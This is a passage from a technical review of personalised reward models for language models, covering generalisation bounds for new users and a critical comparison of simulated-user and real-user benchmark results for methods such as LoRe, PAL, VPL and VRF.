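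Proposition 4 in the paper's appendix limits the size of the weights in a logistic regression instead of counting parameters. The regression's input is the concatenated embeddings of the user, the prompt and the two responses. Read literally, this design can't personalise in the way a reward model needs to, because the user's embedding adds the same amount to every prediction for that person, whatever the responses. It could represent a user's habit of picking the first response, but not that user's preference for short answers.

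Proposition 2 covers seen users if the population is the fixed group of people in the training data and the data collection returns to them many times. For unseen users, Barreto and colleagues fold adaptation into the predictor. The system then makes each prediction in three steps:

1. It collects k comparisons from the person.
2. It fits the person's weights to those comparisons, with the shared part frozen.
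3. It uses these weights to predict another comparison from the same person.

The model now computes the weights as an intermediate result, and the only free parameters are in the shared part. Proposition 2 then bounds the excess error after adaptation, provided that training uses the same three steps.

Barreto and colleagues' own model, RFM, learns each training user's weights together with the features, so this guarantee doesn't apply to the version they tested. Meta Reward Modeling and VRF come closer to the case it covers, because they estimate each training user's weights from some comparisons and measure the loss on other comparisons.

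### Is one comparison per person enough?

The obvious objection to the advice to collect one comparison per person is that a single answer is far too little to estimate that person's weights. In joint training, it also prevents the model from learning useful features. Suppose the only feature is the number of commas. If the two responses have different numbers of commas, a positive or negative weight on commas explains whichever one the user picks, and only a second comparison from the same user could contradict that weight. Each user's weight can therefore fit their one comparison almost perfectly, so a better feature would barely lower the training loss.

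The covering number in Proposition 2 reflects this problem. Suppose each person has five weights with ten possible values each. Every person in the population then adds 11.5 to ln C. If the training users are all different people, g is more than 11.5 times N, and the bound exceeds 15 no matter how many people take part. The advice comes from Proposition 1, where the predictor is fixed and there are no weights to estimate. Barreto and colleagues observe that one comparison per draw is eventually enough if the sampling keeps returning to the same people, but each person then makes many comparisons.

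Including adaptation removes the table of weights, but predicting one comparison per person then requires k + 1 comparisons from each person. With k = 30, a budget of 1,000 comparisons covers only 32 people, and with the same variances as before, the bound in Proposition 1 is 0.17 instead of 0.024. Using each fit to predict five comparisons instead of one would cover 28 people and lower the bound slightly, to 0.14. One prediction per person is no longer the best allocation, because each new person needs 30 comparisons before the first prediction.

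Chen and colleagues' bound for unseen users leads to a similar rule. If each newcomer will supply k comparisons, the theorem requires at least k from every training user. Beyond that, adding training users lowers the bound's term for the shared part of the model, but collecting more comparisons from each user doesn't. A developer should therefore collect about as many comparisons from each training user as a newcomer will provide, and spend the rest of the budget on recruiting people.

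### Assumptions behind the guarantees

None of these bounds requires people to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Each person can answer according to their own probabilities, and any mismatch with the model raises the benchmark's loss as well. However, the results rely on other assumptions that real systems violate.

Chen and colleagues prove their theorems only for PAL-A with a linear map, not for PAL-B or the nonlinear networks used for their main results.

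*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) drops the linear map. The shared features can come from a neural network, and only the user weights have to enter linearly, as in RFM and LoRe. Kang studies a system that shows responses to users, observes their picks and refits the whole model after every round. The regret in a round is the reward a user loses because the model's top choice isn't the response they would value most. If the users meet a diversity condition, the total expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. If they don't, this total grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learning method in a class that Kang defines.

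The condition requires the users' weights, taken together, to cover every direction of reward that could change which response is best. Roughly, the model can learn a feature from comparisons only if some of the users making them care about it. If nobody in the training data cares about humour, the model can't learn to measure it from their choices.

This suggests recruiting people with varied tastes as well as large numbers of them, but it doesn't guarantee anything for new users. Kang's main theorems assume a finite set of users, each with their own weights in the model, and don't cover anybody outside that set. They also require each user's best response to beat every other by a fixed margin. This is awkward for text, because removing one comma from the best answer would have to lower the reward by at least that margin, unless the two versions count as the same response. Kang defends the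 margin by arguing that people often can't judge small differences reliably.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the two responses in each comparison are independent random points spread evenly over a sphere. Real pairs answer the same prompt, so they may differ mainly in a few respects, such as length or tone. In the proof, the even spread keeps the gap between the two responses' scores moderate. If all the differences lay in one direction and the prototypes kept their length, the personal term could grow from √(K/n) to √(DK/n). For D = 16, K = 5 and n = 20, that is 2 instead of 0.5. Barreto and colleagues' propositions don't need this assumption, and also allow typical prompts to differ from person to person.

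Both groups also assume that training finds the candidate with the lowest training loss. In practice, developers run gradient descent for a limited time on a problem with many local minima. Barreto and colleagues' main simulations, for instance, stop after 6,000 updates. Proposition 1 does not need this assumption, because it applies to any fixed predictor, however the developer obtained it.

### Minorities, new populations and generic embeddings

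The bounds for unseen users are averages over people, so they guarantee little for any particular minority. An average excess error of 0.05 could mean an excess of 1, the largest possible, for 5% of unseen users and zero for the rest. The benchmark is also an average, so if the best K prototypes for the population all suit the majority, a model can match the benchmark and still predict poorly for people whose tastes no mixture of those prototypes can represent.

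A guarantee for an individual is possible once the features are frozen. Barreto and colleagues note that Proposition 2 then applies to adaptation alone, with a population of one person. V_between is zero, and the only candidates are the possible settings of that person's weights. With five weights, ten possible values for each and V_within at 0.05, the excess error is at most 0.90 after 30 comparisons and 0.09 after 1,000. These bounds hold equally for minority users, but the excess error is measured only against the best weights that the frozen features allow.

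The results for unseen users also assume that newcomers come from the same population as the training users. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.1 for a majority of 90% and 0.5 for a minority of 10%, for an overall average of 0.14. If the minority makes up 40% of the newcomers, the average rises to 0.26. Even if each group's loss were unknown, the new average couldn't exceed four times the old one, or 0.56, because no group's share has grown more than fourfold. No such limit exists if the newcomers include a group that was absent from training.

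A generic embedding gets at most a guarantee about the population average. Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem concerns weights fitted to the newcomer's own comparisons, and its personal term is infinite when there are no comparisons. Proposition 1 applies without any folding, because a generic embedding gives everybody the same prediction. A developer can measure the embedding's loss on people outside the training data and calculate how far the population's average loss might be from the measured loss. The average can't fall below the limit for user-blind predictions, and it may hide large errors for some people.

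Proposition 2 also limits the excess error of a user-blind model, but only if the model minimises the pooled loss, L_0. P-RLHF minimises a blend of L_0 and the users' individual losses, so e0 may not be the best user-blind predictor the training data could give. Averaging the seen users' weights in PAL doesn't minimise L_0 either. For both defaults, testing on many new people gives a firmer guarantee than training theory does.

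## Experiments with simulated users

When a reward model poorly predicts a real new user's choices, either the method has failed or the person chose inconsistently. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by simulating the users. They keep real prompts and responses but let a rule or another model pick the winner of each pair. The picks follow the rule every time, so a model that had learned the rule would score 100%. A high score shows that a method can recover a structure the experimenters put into the data, but not that people's preferences have that structure.

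### Long and short summaries

Li and colleagues built a simple test from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and the ID of the worker who judged each pair. They kept the IDs of the ten most active workers but replaced their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They then trained a six-billion-parameter language model on these comparisons with P-DPO.

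The model learned the rule so thoroughly that, when it summarised 50 posts, it wrote long summaries for the seven majority workers and empty ones for the other three. No training summary was empty, but an empty summary is the shortest possible one, so it is the right answer under this rule. A real person who likes brevity would presumably not want one. With the generic embedding e0, the summaries were about as long as those of a user-blind model trained on the same data.

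The generic embedding and the user-blind model also had nearly identical accuracy on unseen workers, at about 55%. Li and colleagues intended the two to match, but both were well below the limit for a system that ignores the user. Of the 11,373 test comparisons from unseen workers, 64% came from workers who preferred long summaries, so a program that always picked the longer summary would score about 64%. On seen workers, the user-blind model was right 75% of the time for the majority and 25% for the minority, which means that it favoured the longer summary in only about three quarters of the pairs.

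Li and colleagues repeated the test with 40 training workers, and e0's accuracy on unseen workers rose to 57.85%. This is weak evidence that more training users help, because the group of unseen workers changed too. Always picking the longer summary would have scored 71% on the new group.

The cluster version of P-RLHF was also tested on the simulated population, which has exactly two groups. With two clusters, its accuracy was only 72.8% on seen workers and 51.2% on the minority. With five clusters, it was 91.1%. This shows that a model can have the right number of clusters and still fail to learn the groups in training.

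### The 36 points between PAL and P-DPO

Chen and colleagues trained PAL on the same ten workers. They used 31 other workers, who had each judged at least 100 pairs, as newcomers and randomly assigned 70% of these newcomers to prefer long summaries. PAL scored 91.63% using ten comparisons from each newcomer, while P-DPO scored 55.34% using none.

The two scores also come from different sets of unseen workers, because Chen and colleagues took the P-DPO figure from Li and colleagues' paper.

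The 36-point gap splits roughly into three parts. If the 31 workers count equally, always picking the longer summary would score about 70% on them, which is the limit for any method that has no information about new users. PAL scores 22 points above that limit. Another 6 points arise because Li and colleagues' unseen workers included more people who prefer short summaries, which lowers the limit to 64%. The last 8 points are how far e0 falls below 64%. A like-for-like test would either let P-DPO fit an offset to the same ten comparisons, or give PAL no comparisons and use the average of the seen users' weights.

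PAL's appendix reports how accuracy changes with the number of comparisons from each new user. PAL's small versions train only small networks on top of a frozen language model, while the large versions also train the language model.

| Version | Seen workers | 10 comparisons | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL-B, large | 92.8% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| PAL-B, small | 79.5% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
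| PAL-A, large | 90.0% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| PAL-A, small | 52.9% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 50.5% | 50.4% |

Chen and colleagues report in a chart in the same appendix that PAL is already ahead of P-DPO and the user-blind model after two comparisons, the fewest shown. This quick learning is to be expected, because these models have two prototypes and weights that sum to one. Each new user therefore has only one unknown number, and a single choice shows which length they prefer. For the large PAL-B, going from ten comparisons to 100 adds only 0.3 points. Most of its remaining errors must come from the shared part of the model, which has to estimate length from a language model's representation of the text.

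The small PAL-A is close to guessing even for seen workers. Its shared part has hardly learned to measure length, and more comparisons from a newcomer can't make up for that. The large PAL-A scores 90% on seen workers but stays near 74% on newcomers, however many comparisons they supply. This could happen if the fit stops at a poor solution, since PAL-A's fit is not guaranteed to be convex when the shared mapping is a neural network.

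Newcomers would be harder to place if they sometimes contradicted themselves. Suppose each worker followed their own rule only 70% of the time. A system given this rate, and the fact that 70% of people prefer long summaries, should place a newcomer in the minority only if they pick the short summary in at least six of ten comparisons. It would then misplace 15% of the minority and 5% of the majority. With only two comparisons, it would misplace 51% of the minority.

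### Known ideal points

Chen and colleagues also tested PAL-A on simulated users who satisfy its assumptions exactly. The items were random vectors, the true shared mapping was linear, and each user always picked the item closer to their ideal point. In one test, each of 100 users had one of three true ideal points and supplied 100 comparisons. PAL-A scored 72.2% with one prototype, 84.0% with two and 91.3% with three. The single prototype ended up near the centre of the three true points, an average that matched no user. With three prototypes, the model found all three points.

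The researchers trained models with five prototypes on 50 comparisons from each seen user, then varied the number of comparisons from each new user between five and 100. About 40 were enough to bring accuracy close to that for seen users. This is more than in the length experiment, probably because a model with five prototypes has to estimate four numbers per person instead of one.

A third simulation used statements that Anthropic had collected for various personas. Each simulated person had one interest, such as art or mathematics, and said whether they agreed with a statement. There were four interests, with 10,000 training users for each, and new users answered between one and 1,000 questions. A model with one prototype has no weights to fit, so their answers made no difference to it. With two prototypes, accuracy rose with the number of answers and then levelled off, and models with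 more prototypes needed more answers. A developer who adds prototypes to cover rarer tastes therefore has to ask every new user more questions.

In a test with images, PAL did much better than a user-blind model on seen users. Chen and colleagues tinted some of the images, with one group of users preferring warm colours and the other cold ones. PAL scored 95.2%, against 75.4% for the user-blind model. The researchers also set aside data from other users, but the reported experiments train and test on the seen ones.

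### Thirteen features and 500 newcomers

To simulate users who differ in more than one respect, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible users. A user picks the response with the higher total score based on these likes and dislikes. The prompts and responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs.

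By default, the experiment had 60 training users and 500 newcomers, and each user had a 70% probability of liking each feature. On average, two random users therefore disagreed on about 5.5 of the 13 features. The reward-feature model (RFM) did not receive the 13 features and had to learn its own from the comparisons. The table shows its accuracy on newcomers with 32 learned features, with 99% confidence intervals over five runs.

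| Comparisons from each newcomer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User-blind model | 62.6% ± 2.5 |
| 1 | 54.8% ± 2.2 |
| 3 | 57.5% ± 1.1 |
| 5 | 58.9% ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5% ± 1.8 |
| 30 | 76.6% ± 7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% ± 3.3 |
| 90 | 79.0% ± 1.7 |

With ten comparisons, RFM is about eight points better than the user-blind model. With five or fewer it is worse, so a newcomer who had answered five questions would get better predictions if the system ignored the answers. Barreto and colleagues find it reassuring that even one comparison gives better results than chance, but the user-blind model is a harder standard, and a product could use it instead. They explain the low start by the many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes that fit a handful of picks. This doesn't explain why accuracy rises by only 4 points between one and five comparisons and then by almost 12 between five and ten. RFM's fitting step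 has no penalty for straying from the population average, and adding one might prevent the poor start.

Even with 90 comparisons, RFM gets 21% of the pairs wrong. The simulated users never contradict themselves, so the errors come from the learned features or the fitted weights. It helped to learn more features than the 13 that generated the users' choices. With at least 32 features, RFM's accuracy hardly fell as the population became more divided, while the accuracy of the model that doesn't distinguish between users dropped.

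Better predictions also led to better choices of response. Barreto and colleagues used two other language models to generate 40 responses to each test prompt, then had RFM and the user-blind model each select one. RFM had adapted to 30 comparisons per newcomer. Its selections won more often under the newcomers' own rules, and its advantage grew with the number of candidate responses.

### More training users, and different ones

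RFM's accuracy on new users also improved as Barreto and colleagues increased the number of training users from 20 to 100. This agrees with their theory, but it doesn't test their advice to spread a fixed number of comparisons over as many people as possible, because the total number of comparisons grew fivefold. They lengthened training in proportion to the number of users, so each user still supplied about the same number of comparisons.

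The default run processed 192,000 comparisons, or about 3,200 for each of the 60 training users. The features RFM learned from this data may be much better than those it could learn from a few comparisons per person.

Another experiment changed the population between training and testing. Newcomers liked each feature with a probability of 65%, while the researchers varied that probability for the training users. The mismatch reduced both models' accuracy, but the user-blind model's fell much more. RFM can correct for a different mix of likes and dislikes by fitting new weights. However, the newcomers cared about the same 13 features as the training users, so the experiment doesn't cover people who care about something that nobody in the training data did.

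### Other ways to use ten comparisons

Barreto and colleagues tried several alternatives on the same 500 newcomers, again with ten comparisons each. In one, they froze all of the user-blind model except its last layer, which they refit for each person. Accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as the 62.6% without refitting.

This fits the earlier point that training on pooled picks does little to make a model learn features that people disagree about. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the features, because the refitted layer has 1,024 weights per person and RFM has 32. Ten comparisons would be too few to fit 1,024 weights well even if the features were useful.

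Another alternative kept the language model frozen but trained a small shared network along with the newcomers' weights, rather than training only those weights. It scored 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five. With 100 comparisons per newcomer, the scores rose to 57.1% and 56.2%, both still below the user-blind model's. This supports freezing the shared features before newcomers arrive, at least with so little data.

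The researchers also prompted two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with ten of a new user's past choices and asked which of two new responses was better. Both were right about half the time. Google and OpenAI have since replaced these 2024 models with much stronger ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

The prompt may also have contributed. It included instructions to act as an impartial judge of quality and to be "as objective as possible". It presented the past choices as help in understanding the task, without any statement that they all came from one person whose taste the model should predict.

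Barreto and colleagues found further evidence for this in a follow-up test, which simulated a user who always prefers the response GPT-4 scored as more helpful. Gemini predicted this user's choices with 63.4% accuracy without examples and 62.0% with ten. The researchers suggest that the models did not use the examples and instead applied a default standard for good answers, which resembles helpfulness but has little to do with adverbs.

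### Reward models in place of people

A rule about adverbs is an odd preference, so some experiments use existing reward models as the simulated users. Because each of these models learned from human judgements, its choices reflect things that people care about, and researchers don't have to specify a list of features.

Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as simulated users to judge the UltraFeedback pairs. They trained RFM on seven of them, treated the eighth as a new user with 50 comparisons, and repeated this with each model as the new user. They did the same with the ten reward models in PersonalLLM, a dataset that includes each model's score for every response. In most cases, RFM matched or clearly beat both the user-blind model and the version with a refitted last layer.

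Two features of the design favour personalisation. First, the reward models agreed on many pairs, so the researchers removed every pair on which six or more of the eight made the same choice. The remaining pairs split 5–3 or 4–4, so a user-blind model can match at most 62.5% of the choices, and it would have done better without the filter. Second, six of the eight UltraFeedback models share a developer with one other model, so the training users often included a model that may have been related to the held-out one.

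Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM to create a much larger population, with 1,000 seen users who had 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users who had nine each. Each simulated user has ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and rates a response by the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a setting that controls how concentrated the weights are. The table gives accuracy on unseen users for three values of this setting.

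| Method | Very diverse users | Moderately diverse | Least diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf reward model | 76.1% | 77.8% | 83.7% |
| User-blind model | 86.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 84.1% | 92.8% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 93.6% | 96.1% |

LoRe roughly halves the user-blind model's errors in the first two populations and reduces them by about two fifths in the third. As expected, personalisation helps less when users are more alike. But even in the most diverse population, the user-blind model is right 86% of the time, probably in part because every comparison pairs the response the user values most with the one they value least. Reward models tend to rank responses the same way when the difference in quality is large. Two fairly good answers would be harder to rank and might reveal more about the user.

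The simulated users also suit LoRe unusually well, because Bose and colleagues generated their preferences as exactly the kind of mixtures that LoRe assumes. The result shows that LoRe can recover such mixtures from nine comparisons per new user. It provides little evidence about how LoRe handles people whose preferences no such mixture can represent.

In the most diverse population, the unseen users differ little from the training users. Almost all of each user's weight falls on a single reward model, so the 2,000 users amount to about ten types, and each unseen user has roughly 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Even in the least diverse population, users' weights are far from even. Two reward models drawn at random according to a user's weights would be the same model 55% of the time on average, compared with 10% if the weights were even.

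In experiments by Bose and colleagues, PAL and VPL did no better on unseen users than a model that ignores who the user is. Both methods' representations of a new user changed little as that person supplied more comparisons. In PAL's own length experiment, by contrast, ten comparisons were enough. Bose and colleagues used a harder population, with ten underlying tastes instead of two. They also built their own versions of both methods on top of fixed text representations, and other settings might have worked better.

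Each of the ten reward models represents an average of many people's judgements rather than one individual's. Barreto and colleagues expect RFM's advantage to be larger with real individuals, because pooling has probably smoothed out some of their differences. But the advantage could also be smaller, because real people are less consistent. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, whereas a person may change their mind or click carelessly, and a method that learns from only ten answers can't easily distinguish an unusual taste from a mistake.

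## Tests on comparisons recorded from real people

Researchers can test a method on real people without recruiting anyone by using judgements that people have already made. They fit a new user's weights to some of that user's judgements and predict the rest. In these tests, most methods improve on a model that ignores differences between users by at most one or two percentage points for unseen users, and some do worse.

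### Many people or many answers

Most of these tests use PRISM or TL;DR. PRISM's roughly 1,500 participants held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. They started the conversations themselves, so almost nobody judged the same responses as anyone else. Most people contributed only five or six conversations.

Researchers have to turn PRISM's scores into comparisons. Lee and colleagues pair only the highest-scored response in a turn with the lowest. Ryan and colleagues pair every response in a turn with every other and drop pairs whose scores are less than 10 points apart. In their filtered version, the median participant has 22 comparisons from five conversations. These contain less information than 22 separate answers would because, for example, a person's ranking of four responses determines all six pairs.

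These tests use TL;DR, the same collection of Reddit summaries as the length experiments, but with the workers' own choices. Experimenters keep 40 workers who have at least 50 labels each and average around 4,000 comparisons. That is enough to measure one person's taste precisely, but 40 people are a small sample. Experimenters also withhold most of the labels, so that a new worker supplies only 50 comparisons for adaptation.

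*One Adapts to Any* keeps data from 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 TL;DR workers. It holds out half of each group as unseen users, and half of each person's comparisons for testing. It reports the average over 20 random splits. Bose and colleagues follow the same procedure, while Lee and colleagues average over five runs.

The reported spread shows how much a score changes between splits of the same people, but it leaves out the uncertainty from having only these people. If workers' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over 20 new workers would typically be off by about 1.1 points, however many labels each one supplied. The difference between two methods varies less because both are tested on the same workers.

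### One method, several scores

The table shows accuracy on unseen users for the same methods in three papers. The TL;DR rows use 100 training comparisons per seen worker.

| Method and dataset | Bose and colleagues | *One Adapts to Any* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-blind model, PRISM | 61.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% |
| VPL, PRISM | 58.2% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| PAL, PRISM | 59.0% | 61.4% | 60.8% |
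| LoRe, PRISM | 71.0% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
| User-blind model, TL;DR | 60.0% | 67.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe, TL;DR | 66.2% | 68.6% | 61.0% |

Some of the differences have known causes. Lee and colleagues fine-tune a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the other two papers train on fixed representations from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues also give every test comparison equal weight, whereas *One Adapts to Any* computes each user's accuracy and then averages over users. The choice of weighting can change the result on TL;DR, where some workers labelled far more comparisons than others.

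Other differences are harder to explain. Bose and colleagues and *One Adapts to Any* both test an off-the-shelf Skywork reward model, apparently the same one, without further training. It scores 57.3% on TL;DR's unseen workers in one paper and 62.6% in the other. Training can't explain that gap, so the papers must differ in how they prepared the data or computed the scores.

Ranking methods by accuracy across papers therefore makes no sense. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) scores 61.6% on PRISM's unseen users in Lee and colleagues' tests. The user-blind model in *One Adapts to Any* scores higher, but this doesn't show that it is the better model. A fairer measure is each method's gain over the user-blind model in the same paper.

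### Gains over the user-blind model

In the next table, the first percentage in each pair is the user-blind model's accuracy and the second is the personalised model's. The ± figures are standard deviations across splits or runs, and the number after TL;DR is the number of training comparisons per seen worker.

| Method and test | Unseen users | Comparisons per new user | Seen users | Unseen users' accuracy | Gain, unseen |
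|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PRISM | 643 | About 4 | 64.0%, 71.0% | 61.0 ± 1.2%, 71.0 ± 1.0% | 10.0 |
| LoRe, TL;DR (100) | 20 | 50 | 60.0%, 65.0% | 60.0 ± 1.2%, 66.2 ± 1.2% | 6.2 |
| LoRe, TL;DR (150) | 20 | 50 | 63.2%, 66.2% | 64.3 ± 1.3%, 66.7 ± 1.1% | 2.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | About 643 | From about 3 conversations | 64.3%, 64.8% | 64.2 ± 0.6%, 64.9 ± 0.4% | 0.7 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, TL;DR (100) | 20 | 50 | 67.8%, 68.7% | 67.8 ± 0.8%, 69.0 ± 0.8% | 1.2 |
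| Meta Reward Modeling, TL;DR (150) | 20 | 50 | 68.1%, 69.0% | 68.2 ± 0.8%, 69.5 ± 0.8% | 1.3 |
| VRF, PRISM | 623 | About 10 | 60.0%, 62.1% | 60.2 ± 0.9%, 61.6 ± 0.5% | 1.4 |
| VRF, TL;DR (150) | 20 | 50 | 61.5%, 63.3% | 60.4 ± 0.6%, 62.4 ± 1.1% | 2.0 |

Neither of the other papers reproduces LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM. *One Adapts to Any* uses the same rule for selecting participants and similar text representations, but finds LoRe 1.1 points below the user-blind model. Lee and colleagues find it 0.5 points below. Their result is weaker evidence, because their set-up may not suit LoRe: in their tests it also loses to the user-blind model by 1.9 points on the simulated users of PersonalLLM, where Bose and colleagues found a gain of 6.9. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Even so, the ten-point gain needs an independent replication before anyone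 relies on it. On TL;DR, LoRe beats the user-blind model in all three papers, though by only 0.6 to 2.0 points in the two re-runs.

The table's scores for Meta Reward Modeling are lower than the paper's headline results, which are 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% and 69.8% on TL;DR. The headline version uses text representations from a newer Skywork model, while the paper indicates that most baselines use the older one, so part of its advantage may come from better representations. With the older model, the gain on PRISM falls from 1.0 to 0.7 points. The paper claims statistical significance only for the headline version.

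VPL doesn't beat the user-blind model on PRISM in any of the three papers, and PAL beats it only in Lee and colleagues' tests, by 0.6 points.

Lee and colleagues also report the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%. On PRISM, over seen and unseen users together, the user-blind model does barely better, with a loss of 0.686, while VRF's loss is 0.635. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen worker, both models do worse than a constant 50%, with losses of 0.728 and 0.720, even though they rank more than 60% of pairs correctly. A product that used these probabilities to decide when it had enough data on a user would be overconfident.

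### More examples from each new user

*One Adapts to Any* varies how many examples each unseen user supplies. Accuracy rises steadily for every method tested, and Meta Reward Modeling is the most accurate at every number of examples. This is some evidence that its small adjustment to each user helps, which its ablations did not settle. LoRe improves noticeably only with larger numbers of examples. Bose and colleagues instead found that LoRe improved quickly while VPL and PAL hardly changed. How accuracy changes with more examples seems to depend on the implementation as much as on the method.

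On PRISM, Lee and colleagues give each new user between one and nine comparisons. VRF scores highest throughout this range, and its lead over PAL, the best competitor, is largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 points. They take this as evidence that VRF infers preferences well from minimal data. But one comparison gives little information about a user, so I suspect much of the lead comes from better shared features. Giving VRF another user's comparison would test this.

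### The worst-served users

*One Adapts to Any* also reports accuracy for the users that Meta Reward Modeling predicts worst. On PRISM, the method averages 64.9% over all unseen users, but 37.9% over the worst tenth, 43.9% over the worst fifth and 53.2% over the worst half. The baselines score lower on these groups.

The score of 37.9% is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because choosing the lowest scores after the test selects the unluckiest users. Suppose that predictions had a 65% chance of being correct for every user, and that each user had nine test comparisons, about as many as in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM. By chance alone, the worst tenth of users would average 37%, the worst fifth 42% and the worst half 53%.

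These figures almost match the reported ones. The number of test comparisons per person may differ in *One Adapts to Any*, but its results are compatible with no real difference between users. To find people whom the method truly serves badly, researchers could select the users with the lowest accuracy on half of the test comparisons and measure their accuracy on the other half. Luck matters much less on TL;DR, where workers average over a thousand test comparisons each, but the worst tenth of the unseen workers there is only two people.

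### SynthesizeMe on disputed pairs

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark for cases where personalisation should matter most. They started with PRISM and with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. They applied three filters:

1. Keep users with at least five comparisons.
2. Keep prompts that GPT-4o-mini rates as suitable for personalisation.
3. Keep pairs on which five language-model judges disagree strongly.

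This left 131 Chatbot Arena users, 89 of them for testing, and 723 PRISM users, 378 of them for testing. The table shows accuracy and 95% confidence intervals with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 56.7 ± 4.1% | 54.4 ± 1.2% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe's persona and examples | 62.0 ± 4.0% | 57.0 ± 1.3% |
| User-blind reward model | 71.5 ± 5.1% | 63.5 ± 1.7% |
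| Reward model with SynthesizeMe's persona | 72.2 ± 5.3% | 64.0 ± 1.7% |

SynthesizeMe helps a language-model judge that was not trained on these datasets. With other judges from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, it raised accuracy in 12 of 14 tests. But a reward model trained on the pooled comparisons predicts choices much better, even without information about the user, and adding a persona barely changes its accuracy. In the smaller Llama versions, the persona lowered the reward model's accuracy on PRISM by 0.1 and 1.2 points.

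The user-blind model also beats VPL and PAL by about 3 to 13 points, but that comparison is unfair to them because the user-blind model was trained on many more examples. Ryan and colleagues used the unfiltered data, which included other comparisons from the test users, though without any indication of who made them. They recommend that developers with thousands of comparisons from their product's own users fine-tune a shared reward model before adding personalisation.

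On Chatbot Arena, the judge's accuracy rises by about 0.8 points for each extra comparison the user supplies, up to 15. Part of this rise may come from a change in which users are tested. For each number of comparisons, Ryan and colleagues keep only users with at least that many, and frequent visitors may be easier to predict.

### Tests without recorded picks

Researchers also test personalised models without a record of which response the user chose. The results then depend on what the researchers use in place of that choice.

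Li and colleagues tested P-RLHF on PRISM by having GPT-4o evaluate 76 samples for 20 users, so the results reflect GPT-4o's judgement of what would suit each person. Their main table combines ten seen users with ten unseen ones, so it can't show how well the generic embedding works for unseen users. With only 76 samples, two equally good systems could easily produce a measured win rate anywhere from 39% to 61%, and the range would be wider for the unseen users alone.

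Lee and colleagues also used a language model as the judge. For each PRISM query, GPT-5 mini wrote eight responses in different styles, and each reward model picked one. GPT-5.1 then compared that pick with the user-blind model's, using the person's demographic details and stated preferences. VRF did best in every group of unseen users, including those who supplied only three to five comparisons. However, the eight styles came from the labels of VRF's own prototypes, which may have given it an advantage. The published win rates are relative to the lowest one, so they rank the methods but don't show how often VRF's picks won.

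LaMP-QA tests personalised answers to people's questions. In a cold-start test on this benchmark, Zhang and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.638 for P-GenRM, against 0.581 for SynthesizeMe with a model of the same size. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method orders the responses exactly as the reference does, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The result favours P-GenRM for new users, but the reference order comes from the benchmark's criteria for a good answer, not from the users' own choices. The difference in correlation also can't be converted into a gain in the accuracy figures above.

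*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026) compares VPL with a ranker trained without preference labels on XRec, where the system explains why a recommendation suits a particular user. The ranker matched VPL, but scores were based on overlap with a reference text, not the user's own choice. In the paper's swap experiment, giving either method another person's data hardly changed its score, so the tie may show only that neither method needed data about the particular user. Still, it suggests that collecting comparisons may not be worth the effort for tasks like this one.

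### Why the gains are smaller than with simulated users

VRF removes 48% of the user-blind model's errors on the most diverse simulated users, but 5% on TL;DR and 4% on PRISM, where the comparisons come from real people. The drop is smaller in LoRe's own paper, where LoRe removes 51% of the errors with simulated users, 26% on PRISM and between 7% and 16% on TL;DR.

Inconsistent answers could produce such a drop. If people pick against their own taste in a share e of the test comparisons, a model that would otherwise score a now scores

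e + a × (1 − 2e)

Reversing a share e of the picks at random multiplies the gap between two models' scores by 1 − 2e. With simulated users, Lee and colleagues' user-blind model scores 90.5% and VRF scores 95.1%. Reversing 35% of the picks would lower these scores to 62.2% and 63.5%. The real scores on PRISM follow a very similar pattern, at 60.2% and 61.6%.

This match doesn't prove that people contradict themselves in a third of their answers, because a model makes the same errors when it can't detect what someone cares about as when people choose at random. Lee and colleagues also use only the highest- and lowest-scored responses, where careless reversals should be rarest. Increasing the language model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises VRF's accuracy on unseen users only from 60.6% to 61.2%, which suggests that model size isn't the main limit.

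Another possible explanation is that people mostly agree, which would leave little to personalise. This can't be the whole explanation, because a good user-blind model would score close to 100% if people agreed and answered consistently. But the models may not yet have learned everything that people agree on. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of training comparisons per TL;DR worker from 100 to 150, the user-blind model improved by 4.3 points on unseen workers and LoRe by only 0.5, which removed much of LoRe's original advantage. Ryan and colleagues' user-blind model also predicts people's choices on many of the pairs on which language-model judges disagree, so people share tastes that those judges miss.

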